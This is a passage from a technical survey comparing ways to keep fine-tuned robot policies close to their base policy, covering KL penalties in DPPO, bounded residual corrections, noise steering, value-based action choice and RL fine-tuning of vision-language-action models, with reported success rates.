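The same Gaussians give a KL divergence from the base policy. Run the fine-tuned chain, and at each step also compute the mean that the frozen base network would have produced from the same noisy chunk. The divergence for one chunk is then

KL(chain) = Σ E[ ‖μ(a^k, s) − μ0(a^k, s)‖² / 2σ_k² ],

where the sum runs over the denoising steps, μ and μ0 are the two means, σ_k is the noise level, and the average is over chains from the fine-tuned policy. The starting noise adds nothing because both policies draw it from the same distribution. The trajectory KL is the expected sum over all chunks in the episode. Since each mean is a linear function of the predicted noise, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between two networks' noise predictions, which is cheap to compute. DPPO doesn't include this penalty, but its likelihoods supply everything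 needed to add one.

The KL between the finished actions is at most the chain KL. This follows from the same sorting argument as the cap on outcomes, with chains grouped by the action they end in. Limiting the chain KL therefore still caps how often any outcome can occur.

But the bound can be very loose. Suppose a one-step base policy turns a noise value z into the action z, and the fine-tuned policy turns it into −z. Both produce the same distribution of actions, so the KL between the actions is zero, but the chain KL is large and grows without limit as the noise added in the step shrinks. A penalty on the chain therefore discourages the policy from changing how it reaches an action, even when the robot's behaviour stays the same.

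Small changes also add up quickly. In Square, suppose fine-tuning shifts each of a chunk's 28 numbers by 1% of its range at each of ten steps, with a noise level of 0.1 throughout. That adds 1.4 nats per chunk and 140 nats over an episode. This total is far too large for the cap to exclude rare outcomes, and the same problem occurs when a Gaussian policy becomes more precise.

The noise level is the most important term in the formula. In the schedule that Ren and colleagues started from, the noise falls to about 0.0001 in the last step, on actions scaled from 0 to 1. At that noise level, shifting the mean of one action coordinate by 0.05 adds 125,000 nats. DPPO uses noise of at least 0.1 when it computes likelihoods, so the same shift adds at most 0.125 nats. This minimum therefore prevents the exploding gradients that Rudner and colleagues found in overconfident Gaussian policies.

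The training noise also changes which policy the KL describes. Ren and colleagues evaluate their fine-tuned policies with a minimum noise of 0.001, at which the 0.05 shift would add 1,250 nats to the KL. A cap calculated with the training noise therefore applies to the noisier policy that collects the data, but not to the steadier one that runs on the robot.

### What keeps DPPO near the demonstrations

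The table lists the settings in DPPO that could act as anchors, with what Ren and colleagues found when they varied them.

| Setting | Value in DPPO | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trained denoising steps | Last 10 of 20 when the input is a state description; with images, a faster sampler with 5 steps | Ten gave the best efficiency; three gave slower learning and lower final success, especially on Can |
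| Minimum noise when acting | Usually 0.01 to 0.1 | Square needed 0.1 to avoid collapse; Can was insensitive |
| Minimum noise in the likelihood | 0.1 | Avoids very large log-probabilities and steadies training |
| PPO clip | 0.001 to 0.1, set so that 10–20% of samples reach it | Strongly affects stability |
| Imitation loss or KL to the base | None | Ren and colleagues tested an imitation loss only on a Gaussian policy |

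The clip is only a trust region. So is a rule that stops an update early if the KL from the previous version of the policy reaches 1, though it never did in practice.

Ren and colleagues say they left out regularisation toward the base policy because exploration stays near the demonstrated behaviour without it. A Gaussian policy explores by adding noise to a finished action, which can push the action in any direction. A diffusion policy adds noise at every denoising step, and each later step pushes the action chunk back toward actions like those in the demonstrations. The noise also acts on the whole chunk, so the deviations are more coherent over time and less jittery.

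The researchers illustrate this with Avoid, a task in which an arm crosses a table between obstacles and the demonstrations contain two distinct routes. In the first round of fine-tuning, the diffusion policy's paths spread widely around both routes. A Gaussian policy's paths were less structured, and a Gaussian mixture policy's paths covered less ground. When the researchers added noise only at the last denoising step, the diffusion policy's paths also lost structure, and learning on the Can and Square tasks slowed. This second comparison is better evidence because it changes the noise while keeping the policy class the same.

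But exploring near the demonstrations doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near them, because the noise spreads around the current policy and moves with it during training. Avoid rewarded only the topmost route, and the policy was free to abandon the other one. In the drawer task, the base policy's behaviour already includes reaching for the upper drawer, so this kind of exploration would keep trying it.

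This explanation also predicts weaknesses, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge. On one lamp-assembly task, DPPO did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy, and they suspect the task needed more aggressive exploration. In a kitchen benchmark where many demonstrations were incomplete, the base policy did not learn every behaviour in the data, and some runs never got past two or three of the four subtasks. With no demonstrations at all, DPPO explored no better than a Gaussian policy.

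The paper tests an explicit anchor only once, on the Gaussian policy. Ren and colleagues trained the policy in simulation to attach a table leg, then ran 20 trials on a real arm. Without an anchor, it reached 88% success in simulation but 0% on the robot, where its motion was jittery. When they also rewarded it for choosing actions to which the frozen base policy assigned high probability, success fell to 53% in simulation but rose to 50% on the robot.

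DPPO, which has no anchor term, reached 80% on the robot. A diffusion policy's structure seems to provide much of an anchor's benefit, at least in preventing jerky motion that works in simulation but not on hardware. However, the comparison changes both the policy class and the anchor, and it doesn't show whether adding an anchor would improve DPPO further.

The imitation term in that test is also only part of a reverse KL penalty. The full penalty includes the new policy's entropy, which rewards the policy for staying as varied as the base. Without the entropy, the imitation term pulls the new policy toward the base policy's single most likely action, which may help explain why the term limited learning so much.

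### Other ways round the missing probability

The simplest alternative, reward-weighted regression, needs no probabilities. It collects actions from the current policy and retrains on them with the usual denoising loss, weighting each action by exp(reward/β). Each round applies this exponential tilt to the current policy rather than the base, so the tilt compounds. After n perfectly fitted rounds, the policy is the base reweighted by exp(n × reward/β). Five rounds at β = 1 raise success from 20% to 97%, the same as one round at β = 0.2. A fixed β therefore anchors the policy less with each round. In Ren and colleagues' tests, a version of this method was strong on the three easier manipulation tasks but fell behind on Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between containers.

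Yang and colleagues object to the length of DPPO's episodes. From random starting weights on two simulated walking tasks, DPPO learned more slowly than ordinary PPO on a simple network. Their method, NCDPO, draws all the random numbers for a chain in advance and treats them as part of the observation. Given those numbers, the whole chain is one deterministic function f(s, z) of the observation and the noise. NCDPO adds a final Gaussian with a learned standard deviation σ around f, applies PPO to that single Gaussian, and passes the gradient back through every denoising step. (Noise steering is the mirror image, since it freezes f and learns which z to feed it.)

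NCDPO matched PPO's efficiency from random weights and beat DPPO on the walking tasks. On the manipulation tasks, starting from demonstrations, NCDPO and DPPO performed comparably. To anchor NCDPO to the base, one could run both networks on the same noise and penalise ‖f(s, z) − f0(s, z)‖²/2σ², where f0 is the base policy's chain with the same σ added. This leaves one term per chunk instead of ten or twenty, but the penalty is still too large. With σ = 0.1, the policy that turns z into −z gets a penalty of 200 nats even though it behaves exactly like the base.

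Flow policies pose a difficulty because their usual sampler adds no noise after the start. *RoboFFT* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method called ReinFlow, which injects noise at each step of the flow. The steps then have Gaussian probabilities, so PPO can train them much as DPPO does, and a KL from the base can be computed in the same way. If the two velocities differ by d throughout and the injected noise adds up to a standard deviation of η, the chain KL is d²/(2η²). With η = 0.25, a velocity difference that moves one number by 0.1 adds 0.08 nats. Halving the noise would quadruple that, and with no noise the chain KL is infinite for any change. The choice of exploration noise therefore also sets how tightly a given β holds the policy to the base.

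RoboFFT, Li and colleagues' own method, works on the finished action. It adds a known amount of noise to an action the robot has executed and measures how well the network predicts that noise. A network that predicts it well probably gives the action a high probability, so the drop in error from the old policy to the new one can replace the log-ratio in PPO. This error is the same loss that trained the base policy, and no gradient has to pass through a chain. Policy and value updates ran 1.5 times faster than ReinFlow's on average, and 38 times faster than DPPO's on four tasks, not counting the time to collect data.

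The substitute is good enough for PPO but doubtful as a measure of distance from the base. When Li and colleagues compared it with ratios from a ReinFlow-style calculation, at least 90% of the values late in training were within 5% of those ratios, but the rank correlation was only about 0.2. Nearly all the ratios were probably close to 1, where a small relative error is weak evidence of accuracy. If the true ratio is 1.01, an estimate of 1.03 is only 2% off, but its logarithm is about three times the true value, and a KL is an average of logarithms. The method also assumes that an error term is similar for the two policies being compared. That is plausible for successive versions of one policy, but less so for a policy and the base it started from 200 updates earlier.

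RoboFFT's diffusion version has what it calls an anchor, an imitation loss on actions drawn from a frozen copy of the policy. The copy is initially the base policy, but whenever the current policy matches or beats the best evaluation score so far, it replaces the copy. After the first replacement, the loss anchors to the best-scoring policy so far instead of the base. If the evaluation had the same flaw as the reward, that policy could be one that exploits the flaw. Li and colleagues used the anchor only on Square and Transport, to prevent collapse. In their ablation on Square, it made little difference to average success and slightly reduced the variation between runs. Reducing the weight of updates from worse-than-average actions mattered far more, and performance deteriorated sharply without it.

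### Success before and after fine-tuning

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Li and colleagues, who tested their flow policy on a real robot with 20 trials per task and had a person judge each trial.

| Task | Base policy | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 60% | 100% |
| Inserting a peg | 50% | 100% |
| Pouring | 45% | 90% |
| Retrieving an object from a cabinet | 25% | 85% |

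These runs did use an imitation anchor. Between offline rounds, Li and colleagues retrained the policy on its new data together with the original demonstrations, to stop it "drifting away from reliable human behaviors". On the eggplant task, imitation on the same amount of data without RL reached only 70%, so RL accounts for most of the gain. That comparison doesn't measure how much the anchor helped or hurt.

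In simulation results from 2024, DPPO raised success on the Transport task above 90% from state descriptions and above 50% from images. A Gaussian policy that started at 0% from images stayed there. DPPO also improved the base policy in all six furniture-assembly settings, while the Gaussian policy's success rate fell to zero in most runs in four of those settings. In Li and colleagues' more recent comparison, RoboFFT matched DPPO and ReinFlow on the easy manipulation tasks and tended to improve more steadily on the hard ones, especially from images.

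*REFINE-DP* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies DPPO to a humanoid's diffusion policy, which plans walking speed and hand positions, and reports over 90% success in simulation on tasks such as opening doors and carrying boxes. A separate controller turns the plan into joint movements, and in the full method RL trains both together. That would complicate an anchor on the planner, because the cap on outcomes depends on the environment responding to commands in the same way before and after fine-tuning. If the controller has also changed, the same plan can produce different movements, and a KL computed only on the plan doesn't measure that difference.

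### Limits on movement when β is zero

Even without a penalty, a diffusion policy's exploration noise limits which actions it tries during fine-tuning, and frozen denoising steps limit which parts of the denoising chain can change. Neither sets a fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the base.

With noise of 0.1 and a clip of 0.01, a sample one standard deviation from the mean reaches the clip once the mean has moved by about 0.001. Less noise would make this distance even smaller if the likelihood used the same noise. But the clip limits only how far the mean moves in each round, not how far it moves in total. Over the 201 rounds that Li and colleagues ran on Square, movement in a constant direction could shift the mean of one denoising step by a fifth of the whole action range.

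Low noise is a poor anchor in practice too. It narrows what the policy tries without keeping it close to the base. Ren and colleagues found that training on the Square task collapsed when the noise was too low, and Li and colleagues saw the same with their flow policy. Ren and colleagues suspect that the policy over-optimises a narrow set of samples. DPPO's floor on the noise used to compute likelihoods may also contribute. When the robot acts with noise of 0.01 but the likelihood is computed with 0.1, the mean can move roughly ten times as far before reaching the clip.

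Freezing the early denoising steps is a more promising restraint. DPPO runs them with the original weights and trains a copy of the network for the rest, so the frozen steps add nothing to the chain KL. The copy can still output any mean, and in principle its last step alone could override the earlier steps. In practice, training only three steps was too few to reach full performance on the Can task, while training ten of the twenty led to almost no loss in performance.

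Of these experiments, Avoid comes closest to the drawer problem, because the policy is rewarded for favouring one demonstrated behaviour over another. Training 15 or all 20 steps worked best there, training ten did about as well as a Gaussian policy, and training fewer than ten did worse. This suggests that the early steps help determine which route the arm takes, and that freezing them makes the route harder to change. A KL penalty does little to prevent that kind of shift. But freezing the early steps would hinder a shift toward the correct drawer as much as a shift toward the wrong one.

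## What changes when the base policy is frozen and only a correction is learned?

DPPO can freeze some of a diffusion policy's denoising steps. Residual reinforcement learning freezes the whole base policy and trains a second, usually much smaller network to correct its actions. The robot executes

a = a_base + a_res,

where a_base is the frozen policy's action and a_res is the correction. Training needs neither action probabilities from the base policy nor gradients through it, so the method works on diffusion, flow and VLA policies alike.

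Because the base policy is frozen, switching off the correction restores it. When the correction is on, frozen weights alone do little to guarantee that the combined policy stays near the base. The correction network could learn to output a_new − a_base, which cancels the base action a_base and replaces it with any other action a_new. Limiting the size of the correction keeps the combined policy near the base.

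### From hand-written controllers to cloned policies

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, started from controllers that were written by hand or that planned with a physics model. The RL algorithm picks a correction, the controller adds its own action, and the robot executes the sum. Any standard RL algorithm can learn the correction because it treats the controller as part of the environment. In one simulated task, a controller designed for a high-friction block pushed a slippery block off the table. After a million training steps, the corrected controller pushed the block to its target, while a robot trained from scratch with RL for the same number of steps never touched it.

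Silver and colleagues initialized the last layer of the correction network to zero, so that training starts from exactly the original controller's behaviour. They also trained the critic alone for a while first, but Ma and colleagues later found this precaution unhelpful in their own experiments. The learned part acts as a correction when the original controller is nearly perfect, but when the controller is poor, Silver and colleagues say, its actions serve only as "hints" for exploration, and the final policy may end up far from the original behaviour.

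Johannink and colleagues developed the same idea at the same time and tested it on a real robot that inserted blocks. In 2021, according to the history in *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), Alakuijala and colleagues replaced the hand-written controller with a camera-based policy cloned from demonstrations. ResiP (2024) added the correction to a policy that outputs action chunks, and its correction network takes a new observation at every step. ResiP learned with PPO, which needed too much practice for a real robot. More recent methods need little enough practice to train on hardware.

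### A bound that helps learning

*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) limits the correction directly. It squashes each component of the network's output to between −1 and 1, then multiplies it by a constant α, so each component of the correction stays between −α and α. This limit is meant to keep random corrections from ruining precise movements. In one simulated task, the robot must insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance. If early exploration knocks the peg off course in every attempt, a reward given only for success stays at zero and the network has nothing to learn from.

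The method also phases in the correction gradually. At each training step, the robot adds the correction to the base action with probability ε and otherwise executes the base action alone. The probability ε rises from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, from 30,000 to 8 million depending on the task. The robot therefore still succeeds sometimes while the correction is nearly random. This schedule protects early training but does not limit the finished policy, which uses the correction at every step.

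On eight simulated tasks, Policy Decorator raised the success rates of one type of base policy from between 15% and 78% to nearly 100%. Yuan and colleagues tested every combination of its parts on two of the tasks, stacking cubes and pushing a chair. A correction with neither the bound nor the gradual hand-over improved the base policy too little. The bound was essential, and the hand-over made learning faster still. Handing over too quickly could make training fail completely.

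Very small values of α reduced the final success rate, and very large ones slowed learning. Final success rates were similar across a wide range of values in between, from 0.03 to 0.1 for the cubes and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the chair.

That makes the method easier to tune, but it also makes the success rate a poor guide to how tight the bound should be. A chair-pushing policy with α = 0.5 may stray five times as far from each base action as one with α = 0.1 and succeed just as often. Yuan and colleagues usually set α close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations, and a correction that large can cancel a typical base action or double it. For one task, turning a pen in a simulated hand, they used 0.2, 0.3 or 0.8 depending on the base policy and on whether it worked from images. They chose these values for efficient learning, so an engineer who wants the policy to stay close to the base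 would have to look for the smallest α that still works.

### ResFiT on a humanoid robot

*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents ResFiT, a method that made residual RL efficient enough to train a real humanoid with two five-fingered hands.

1. Clone a policy that outputs action chunks, then freeze it.
2. Run the frozen policy with random noise added to its actions, and store the results as initial data for the critic.
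3. At each step of practice, give the correction network the current observation and the base action. It outputs a correction for that step only.
4. Train a critic to estimate the value of the summed action. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own practice.
5. Adjust the correction network to raise the critic's estimate, and repeat from step 3.

Correcting single steps instead of whole action chunks makes the learning problem much smaller. On the humanoid, a single action contains 29 numbers and a chunk contains 870. ResFiT is also off-policy, so it keeps learning from old experience, whereas PPO discards its data after each round. On a simulated task in which two arms put a lid on a box, ResFiT converged after about 200,000 steps, compared with 40 million for a correction trained with PPO.

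With only a sparse success reward, ResFiT reached nearly perfect success on all five simulated tasks, which ranged from putting a can in a bin to loading a coffee machine with two hands. On the coffee task, every method without action chunks failed. Retraining the base policy on its own successful attempts was stable but brought little improvement. Ankile and colleagues suspect that the base policy lacked precision, which is hard for a policy to gain by imitating its own successes.

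On the real robot, a person judged each attempt. The first task was to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a container. The base policy succeeded in 14% of attempts and failed mostly because the hand hovered or missed its grasp. After 134 practice attempts, which took about 15 minutes of robot time, success rose to 64%. In the second task, the right hand passed a soft package to the left, which put it in a container. Success rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or 76 minutes. The researchers compared the old and new policies from matched starting positions without knowing which was which.

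Ankile and colleagues regard the frozen base as an implicit safety constraint. Policies they trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. They acknowledge that, because of this constraint, the method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies while remaining stable. They suggest training the base policy to reproduce the corrected behaviour and then learning a new correction on top. That would allow further improvement, but each repetition would also change the base policy that serves as the anchor.

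Freezing may also help a policy keep working in settings where it wasn't trained. Zhao, Haldar and colleagues (2025), in *Touch begins where vision ends*, trained corrections for four delicate tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, against a plain green background. In three new, cluttered scenes, the corrected policies succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts and the base policies in 62. Policies trained by RL from scratch, with the demonstrations as extra data, never succeeded there. That comparison is confounded, because Zhao and colleagues varied the image backgrounds while training the corrections but not while training from scratch. Still, 45 minutes of RL in one setting did not damage the base policy's ability to work in others.

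### Human-guided corrections

Two systems from 2026 let a person take over during training. In one, Res-HIL, an operator steers the arm whenever it is heading for failure. The system subtracts the base action from the operator's action and trains the correction network to reproduce the difference. It also penalises the three steps before a takeover. Res-HIL discourages large corrections by adding a penalty of 0.005 times the correction's squared size to the training loss, rather than setting a hard bound.

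That penalty is very weak. A correction of one unit adds 0.005, while a successful episode earns a reward of 10. The loss for disagreeing with the operator has 80 times the weight of the penalty. Res-HIL therefore learns to reproduce the operator's corrections even when they are large, so the policy is anchored much more firmly to the operator than to the base policy.

Iavorskaia and colleagues compared methods on a real robot arm, including ACT and HIL-SERL. ACT is the cloned policy without RL. HIL-SERL uses human guidance but trains a complete policy instead of a correction.

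| Final success rate | Easy peg | Hard peg | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Res-HIL, 20 demonstrations | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL, 20 demonstrations | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| ACT, 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| ResFiT, 100 demonstrations | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

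Freezing the base guarantees that the old policy can be recovered, but the combined policy can still perform much worse, as the last two rows show. A cloned policy that inserted the easy peg in 84% of attempts did so in only 4% after ResFiT trained a correction for it, even though the base weights never changed. ResFiT did much better in its original paper, and the rival team that ran this comparison may not have tuned it as well. In contact-heavy tasks like these, random corrections can also eliminate the successes that a sparse reward depends on.

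The vent task gives the clearest sign that corrections preserve a demonstrated method. The robot had to insert one edge of a lid and then the other, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL pushed it straight through in 16% of attempts, while Res-HIL followed the required order every time. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 2 seconds per success while Res-HIL took 6, which fits Ankile and colleagues' remark about speed and aggression. But Iavorskaia and colleagues did not test whether freezing the base caused the difference. On the easy peg task, success fell to 20% when they removed the loss for disagreeing with the operator, so human guidance may explain much of the result.

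*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the correction by a factor between 0 and 1. Its base policies, a diffusion policy and the VLA π0.5, succeeded in 50% to 80% of attempts at three industrial tasks. Human-guided corrections raised this above 90% within 40 to 90 minutes. A correction can also use a sensor that the base policy lacks. Giving the correction network force readings raised success from 50% to 93% on a task that involved plugging a connector into a partly hidden socket.

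Limiting the correction did not make unsupervised practice safe. Without human guidance, residual RL on the plug task triggered 15 emergency stops in an hour because the arm met excessive forces or reached its joint limits. With guidance, it triggered two.

### What a 5 mm limit forbids

In the drawer task, suppose the base policy is reaching for the middle handle, the upper handle is 12 cm away, and the correction can shift each command by at most 5 mm. Whether this limit prevents the correction from redirecting the robot to the upper handle depends on what each command specifies.

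If each command is an absolute position, such as "move to this point", the limit prevents a change of drawer. The base policy keeps outputting the position of the middle handle, and the corrected target is never more than 5 mm from it, however long the episode lasts. If each command is an increment, such as "move this far from where you are", the same network and limit allow a change of drawer because the corrections add up. Over 40 steps, 5 mm corrections can move the hand 20 cm, and 24 steps are enough to reach the upper drawer.

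Ankile and colleagues' humanoid takes absolute joint positions, while Res-HIL's arm takes movements relative to its current position. Most of Yuan and colleagues' arm tasks also use relative movements, but their simulated hand takes absolute joint angles. Even with absolute angles, the same bound on the correction can allow very different movements at the fingertips. One degree at the shoulder of an arm reaching 80 cm moves the hand about 14 mm, and shifts at several joints can add up.

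The base policy may counteract drift. Suppose it takes a new observation at every step and moves the hand back by a tenth of its distance from the intended path. A constant correction of 5 mm per step then pushes the hand only 5 cm off course, where the two movements cancel. A base policy that always headed for the middle drawer would keep the hand well short of the upper one.

But this base policy opens the upper drawer in one of every seven runs. If a few corrections bring the hand nearer to that drawer, the base policy may start reaching for it on its own. This could happen with absolute commands too. Near the point where the base policy chooses a drawer, shifting the hand by 5 mm changes the camera images and might move the next target by 12 cm. The bound limits how far each command can be from the base policy's current command, but not how far the robot can end up from the path it would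 have taken without corrections.

Even if the correction can't influence which drawer the base policy chooses, it can affect how often that drawer opens. Suppose the base policy reaches for the upper drawer in 30% of executions but loses its grip in more than half of those, so the drawer opens in only 14% of executions. If the reward mistakenly counts opening that drawer as a success, the correction could improve the grip until the drawer opens in all 30%. With a correct reward, the correction could at most learn to make the robot lose its grip in those executions, because it can't redirect the robot to the middle drawer.

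Limiting the position correction also doesn't limit the contact force. If a 5 mm correction places the target inside a rigid surface, a controller with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre presses with an extra 10 newtons. At ten times the stiffness, the extra force is 100 newtons.

### Steering the noise of a frozen policy

Noise steering is another way to control a frozen diffusion policy. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker et al., 2025) introduced DSRL, which trains a small network to output the starting noise instead of drawing it at random. This method doesn't need action probabilities. If some starting noise makes the base policy reach for the middle drawer and other noise makes it reach for the upper one, RL can learn to supply the noise that leads to the middle drawer.

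Noise steering strictly limits the kinds of actions available, since every action still comes from the base network, but it does not limit how often the policy chooses each kind. Raising the upper-drawer rate from 14% to 100% would add nearly 2 nats of KL divergence, and DSRL as described has no term that penalises the change. In Luo and colleagues' work, wrong-object failures rose even though the denoiser was frozen. The limit on kinds of actions also weakens if the noise can take extreme values. The base network trained on noise that rarely exceeded 3 in any coordinate, and that training does not determine its output for a value of 10.

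A penalty on the noise could softly limit how far the policy moves from the base policy. The frozen network turns noise into actions in the same way before and after training, so the KL divergence between the two action distributions can't exceed the divergence between the two noise distributions. If the original noise is a standard Gaussian and the new network outputs a Gaussian with the same spread but a shifted mean m, the noise divergence is ‖m‖²/2, which takes one line of code to compute. For a chunk of 28 numbers, shifting each mean by 0.3 adds 1.3 nats. The penalty therefore gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the action distributions without requiring action likelihoods, which are hard to compute for diffusion and flow policies.

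Choosing from a fixed set of noise sequences gives an even simpler cap. With 24 sequences, as in Luo and colleagues' version, no action at a given decision can become more than 24 times as likely as under a random choice from the set. If the policy chooses again at every chunk, these factors multiply, and the cap for five choices together is nearly 8 million.

*RFS* (Su, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) combines noise steering with a correction. One network outputs both the noise for a frozen flow policy and an offset to the resulting action. The paper compares this combination with each method alone on six simulated tasks for an arm with a multi-fingered hand.

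| Success rate | Base policy | Policy Decorator | ResiP | DSRL | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 50% | 52% | 65% | 73% | 90% |
| Picking and placing | 37% | 31% | 57% | 69% | 94% |
| Packing | 30% | 54% | 30% | 64% | 78% |
| Pushing, then grasping | 13% | 18% | 17% | 43% | 72% |
| Stacking | 6% | 0% | 67% | 14% | 95% |
| Pouring | 15% | 17% | 24% | 27% | 87% |

Su and colleagues argue that noise steering changes the overall behaviour while corrections refine its details. Two results support this well. Noise steering did much better than corrections on a task that involves pushing and then grasping, which requires a sequence of different movements. ResiP, a correction method, did much better than noise steering on stacking, which requires precision. But Policy Decorator, another correction method, never succeeded at stacking, so results depend on more than the type of anchor.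 All the figures come from the team that proposed the combined method.

The same pattern appeared on a real robot, although that training was offline and used 50 human corrections. The robot picked and placed unfamiliar objects successfully in 40% of attempts without fine-tuning, 36% with corrections alone, 60% with noise steering alone and 70% with both.

The combination works better partly because it removes both restrictions. The offset lets the robot take actions the base network would never generate, and the noise lets it switch strategies, which a small offset could not do. This added freedom is also a drawback for an engineer who froze the base to limit the robot's behaviour.

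### Letting a value estimate choose

In imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), which Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh introduced in 2023, the frozen base policy and a separately trained RL policy each propose an action at every step. The critic estimates the value of both actions, and the robot executes the one with the higher estimate. IBRL uses the same comparison to compute the critic's training targets.

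If the critic is accurate, choosing whichever action it scores higher would make the robot perform at least as well as the base policy, because the RL policy takes over only where it does better. However, the RL policy's action can differ from the base policy's by any amount, and once the critic always scores the RL action higher, the base policy no longer influences the robot.

The floor depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. Suppose the two actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.056 on average, and these errors can accumulate because later estimates build on earlier ones. A flawed reward is worse, because more practice makes the critic better at predicting the wrong thing. If the reward model wrongly counts opening the upper drawer as a success, an accurate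 critic will assign that action a high value.

In Su and colleagues' experiments, IBRL averaged 20% success over the six tasks, below the flow policy's 25%. It never succeeded at picking and placing, while the flow policy succeeded in 37% of attempts. These results show that having a cloned policy to fall back on doesn't guarantee good performance. They don't prove that the critic chose badly, because IBRL trains its own imitation policy, which may have been weaker than the flow policy. Ankile and colleagues also found that IBRL learned more slowly than ResFiT. On the task of placing a square nut on a rod, ResFiT reached 90% success within 150,000 steps, but IBRL did not.

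### How these limits differ from a KL penalty

| Method | Kind of limit | How it measures distance | Needs the base policy's action probabilities? | Effect on a wrong-drawer rate of 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Soft | Nats | Yes | Doubling it can add as little as 0.07 nats |
| Bounded correction | Hard at each step | Millimetres, degrees or other action units | No | Can hold it down with absolute commands, less so with increments |
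| Squared penalty on the correction | Soft | Squared action units | No | Small corrections that add up stay cheap |
| Noise steering | Hard limit to actions the base network can generate | None within that limit | No | Can rise freely |
| Value-based choice | None | Estimated value only | No | Rises if the critic prefers the wrong drawer |

A bounded correction can make shifts that a KL penalty would penalize heavily. If the base policy is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 mm, a 5 mm shift adds 3.1 nats to the KL divergence, and making it 24 times adds 75. If the base policy is deterministic, any shift makes the divergence infinite. In both cases, a 5 mm bound on the correction allows any shift up to 5 mm without penalty. Corrections therefore suit precise work, where a low-variance base policy is often slightly wrong.

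The squared penalty in Res-HIL matches the KL penalty for a Gaussian base policy with the same variance everywhere. This avoids the exploding penalties that Rudner and colleagues traced to a collapsing variance, but it ignores how much the demonstrations vary at different points in the task. Demonstrators may vary their approach to a handle by several centimetres and their final grip by only a millimetre, yet a shift of a given size receives the same squared penalty in both.

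A limit on trajectory KL also limits how much the probabilities of outcomes can change, but none of these action limits does. A bounded correction could make a one-in-a-million event routine if 5 mm is enough to cause it, for instance by catching a finger on the edge of a glass. For a Gaussian base policy, the bound can be converted into nats if the correction depends only on the situation and not on the sampled action. With a bound of 5 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm in each of three directions, the divergence is at most 0.375 nats per step. Over 100 steps that allows 37.5 nats, far more than the 6.2 needed to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 50%.

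## How are vision-language-action models kept near their base policy?

Four methods for fine-tuning VLAs with RL do not use a KL penalty toward the base policy. Liu and colleagues apply PPO to OpenVLA without any dedicated anchor. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2025) adds an imitation loss to PPO. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou et al., 2026) combines an imitation loss with a critic that estimates the value of each action. RECAP, which Amin and colleagues used to train π\*0.6, labels past actions as good or bad and trains on all of them with supervised learning.

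| Recipe | Model | Algorithm | KL penalty toward the base? | What else limits change | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA | PPO | No | PPO's clip and low-rank weight updates | Simulator: 0.1 for holding the right object, 1 for placing it | 94% success, against 78% for supervised training |
| Wang and colleagues | Octo-small | PPO | No | Imitation of demonstrations and of the policy's own fast successes | Sparse, from the simulator | 93%, against 70% for supervised training on the same demonstrations |
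| FORCE | Octo or π0 | Critic-guided updates | No, its KL term refers to the current policy | Imitation of demonstrations and of the policy's own successes | Sparse | 98% on six real tasks, against 45% for imitation |
| RECAP | π\*0.6 | Supervised learning with advantage labels | No, its reference is all the data so far | Restart from the pretrained checkpoint | A person's success label, minus one point per step | Over 90% on all main tasks except folding diverse laundry |

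Other well-known systems belong to the same families. Amin and colleagues list VLA-RL, RIPT-VLA, SimpleVLA-RL and π_RL among works that apply PPO or a variant directly to a VLA. A KL penalty toward the base is optional in PPO, so a system that uses PPO may or may not have an anchor. According to Liu and colleagues, iRe-VLA combines PPO with imitation learning in two stages. Zhang and colleagues describe ConRFT as optimising a critic's estimates and an imitation loss together, and as relying on human interventions during practice.

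### PPO without a dedicated anchor

A KL penalty would be easy to compute for OpenVLA. The model divides the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and outputs one token per number. The probability of an action is the product of its token probabilities, so computing it doesn't require the integral that makes action probabilities difficult to compute for diffusion policies. A frozen copy of the base policy only has to compute its own probabilities for the same tokens.

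The penalty would ignore the distance between action bins, though, because it depends only on token probabilities. If the base policy gives 1% probability to the bin next to its most probable one, always choosing that bin would add 4.6 nats, although the command changes by only about 0.4% of its range. A bin at the far end of the range would add the same amount if the base policy also gave it 1%.

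Liu and colleagues optimise PPO's clipped objective alone. They make one pass over each batch of experience, because more passes took longer without improving the results. They also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact addition to each layer. LoRA restricts the form of the weight changes but, like freezing layers, doesn't limit how far the robot's behaviour can change.

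In one study, the OpenVLA checkpoint performed poorly on a simulated pick-and-place task, so the researchers trained it on 140 demonstrations before running PPO. This roughly halved the amount of PPO training needed, but runs without the demonstrations eventually reached similar returns. At least on this task, the demonstrations seem to have affected how quickly PPO learned more than its final performance.

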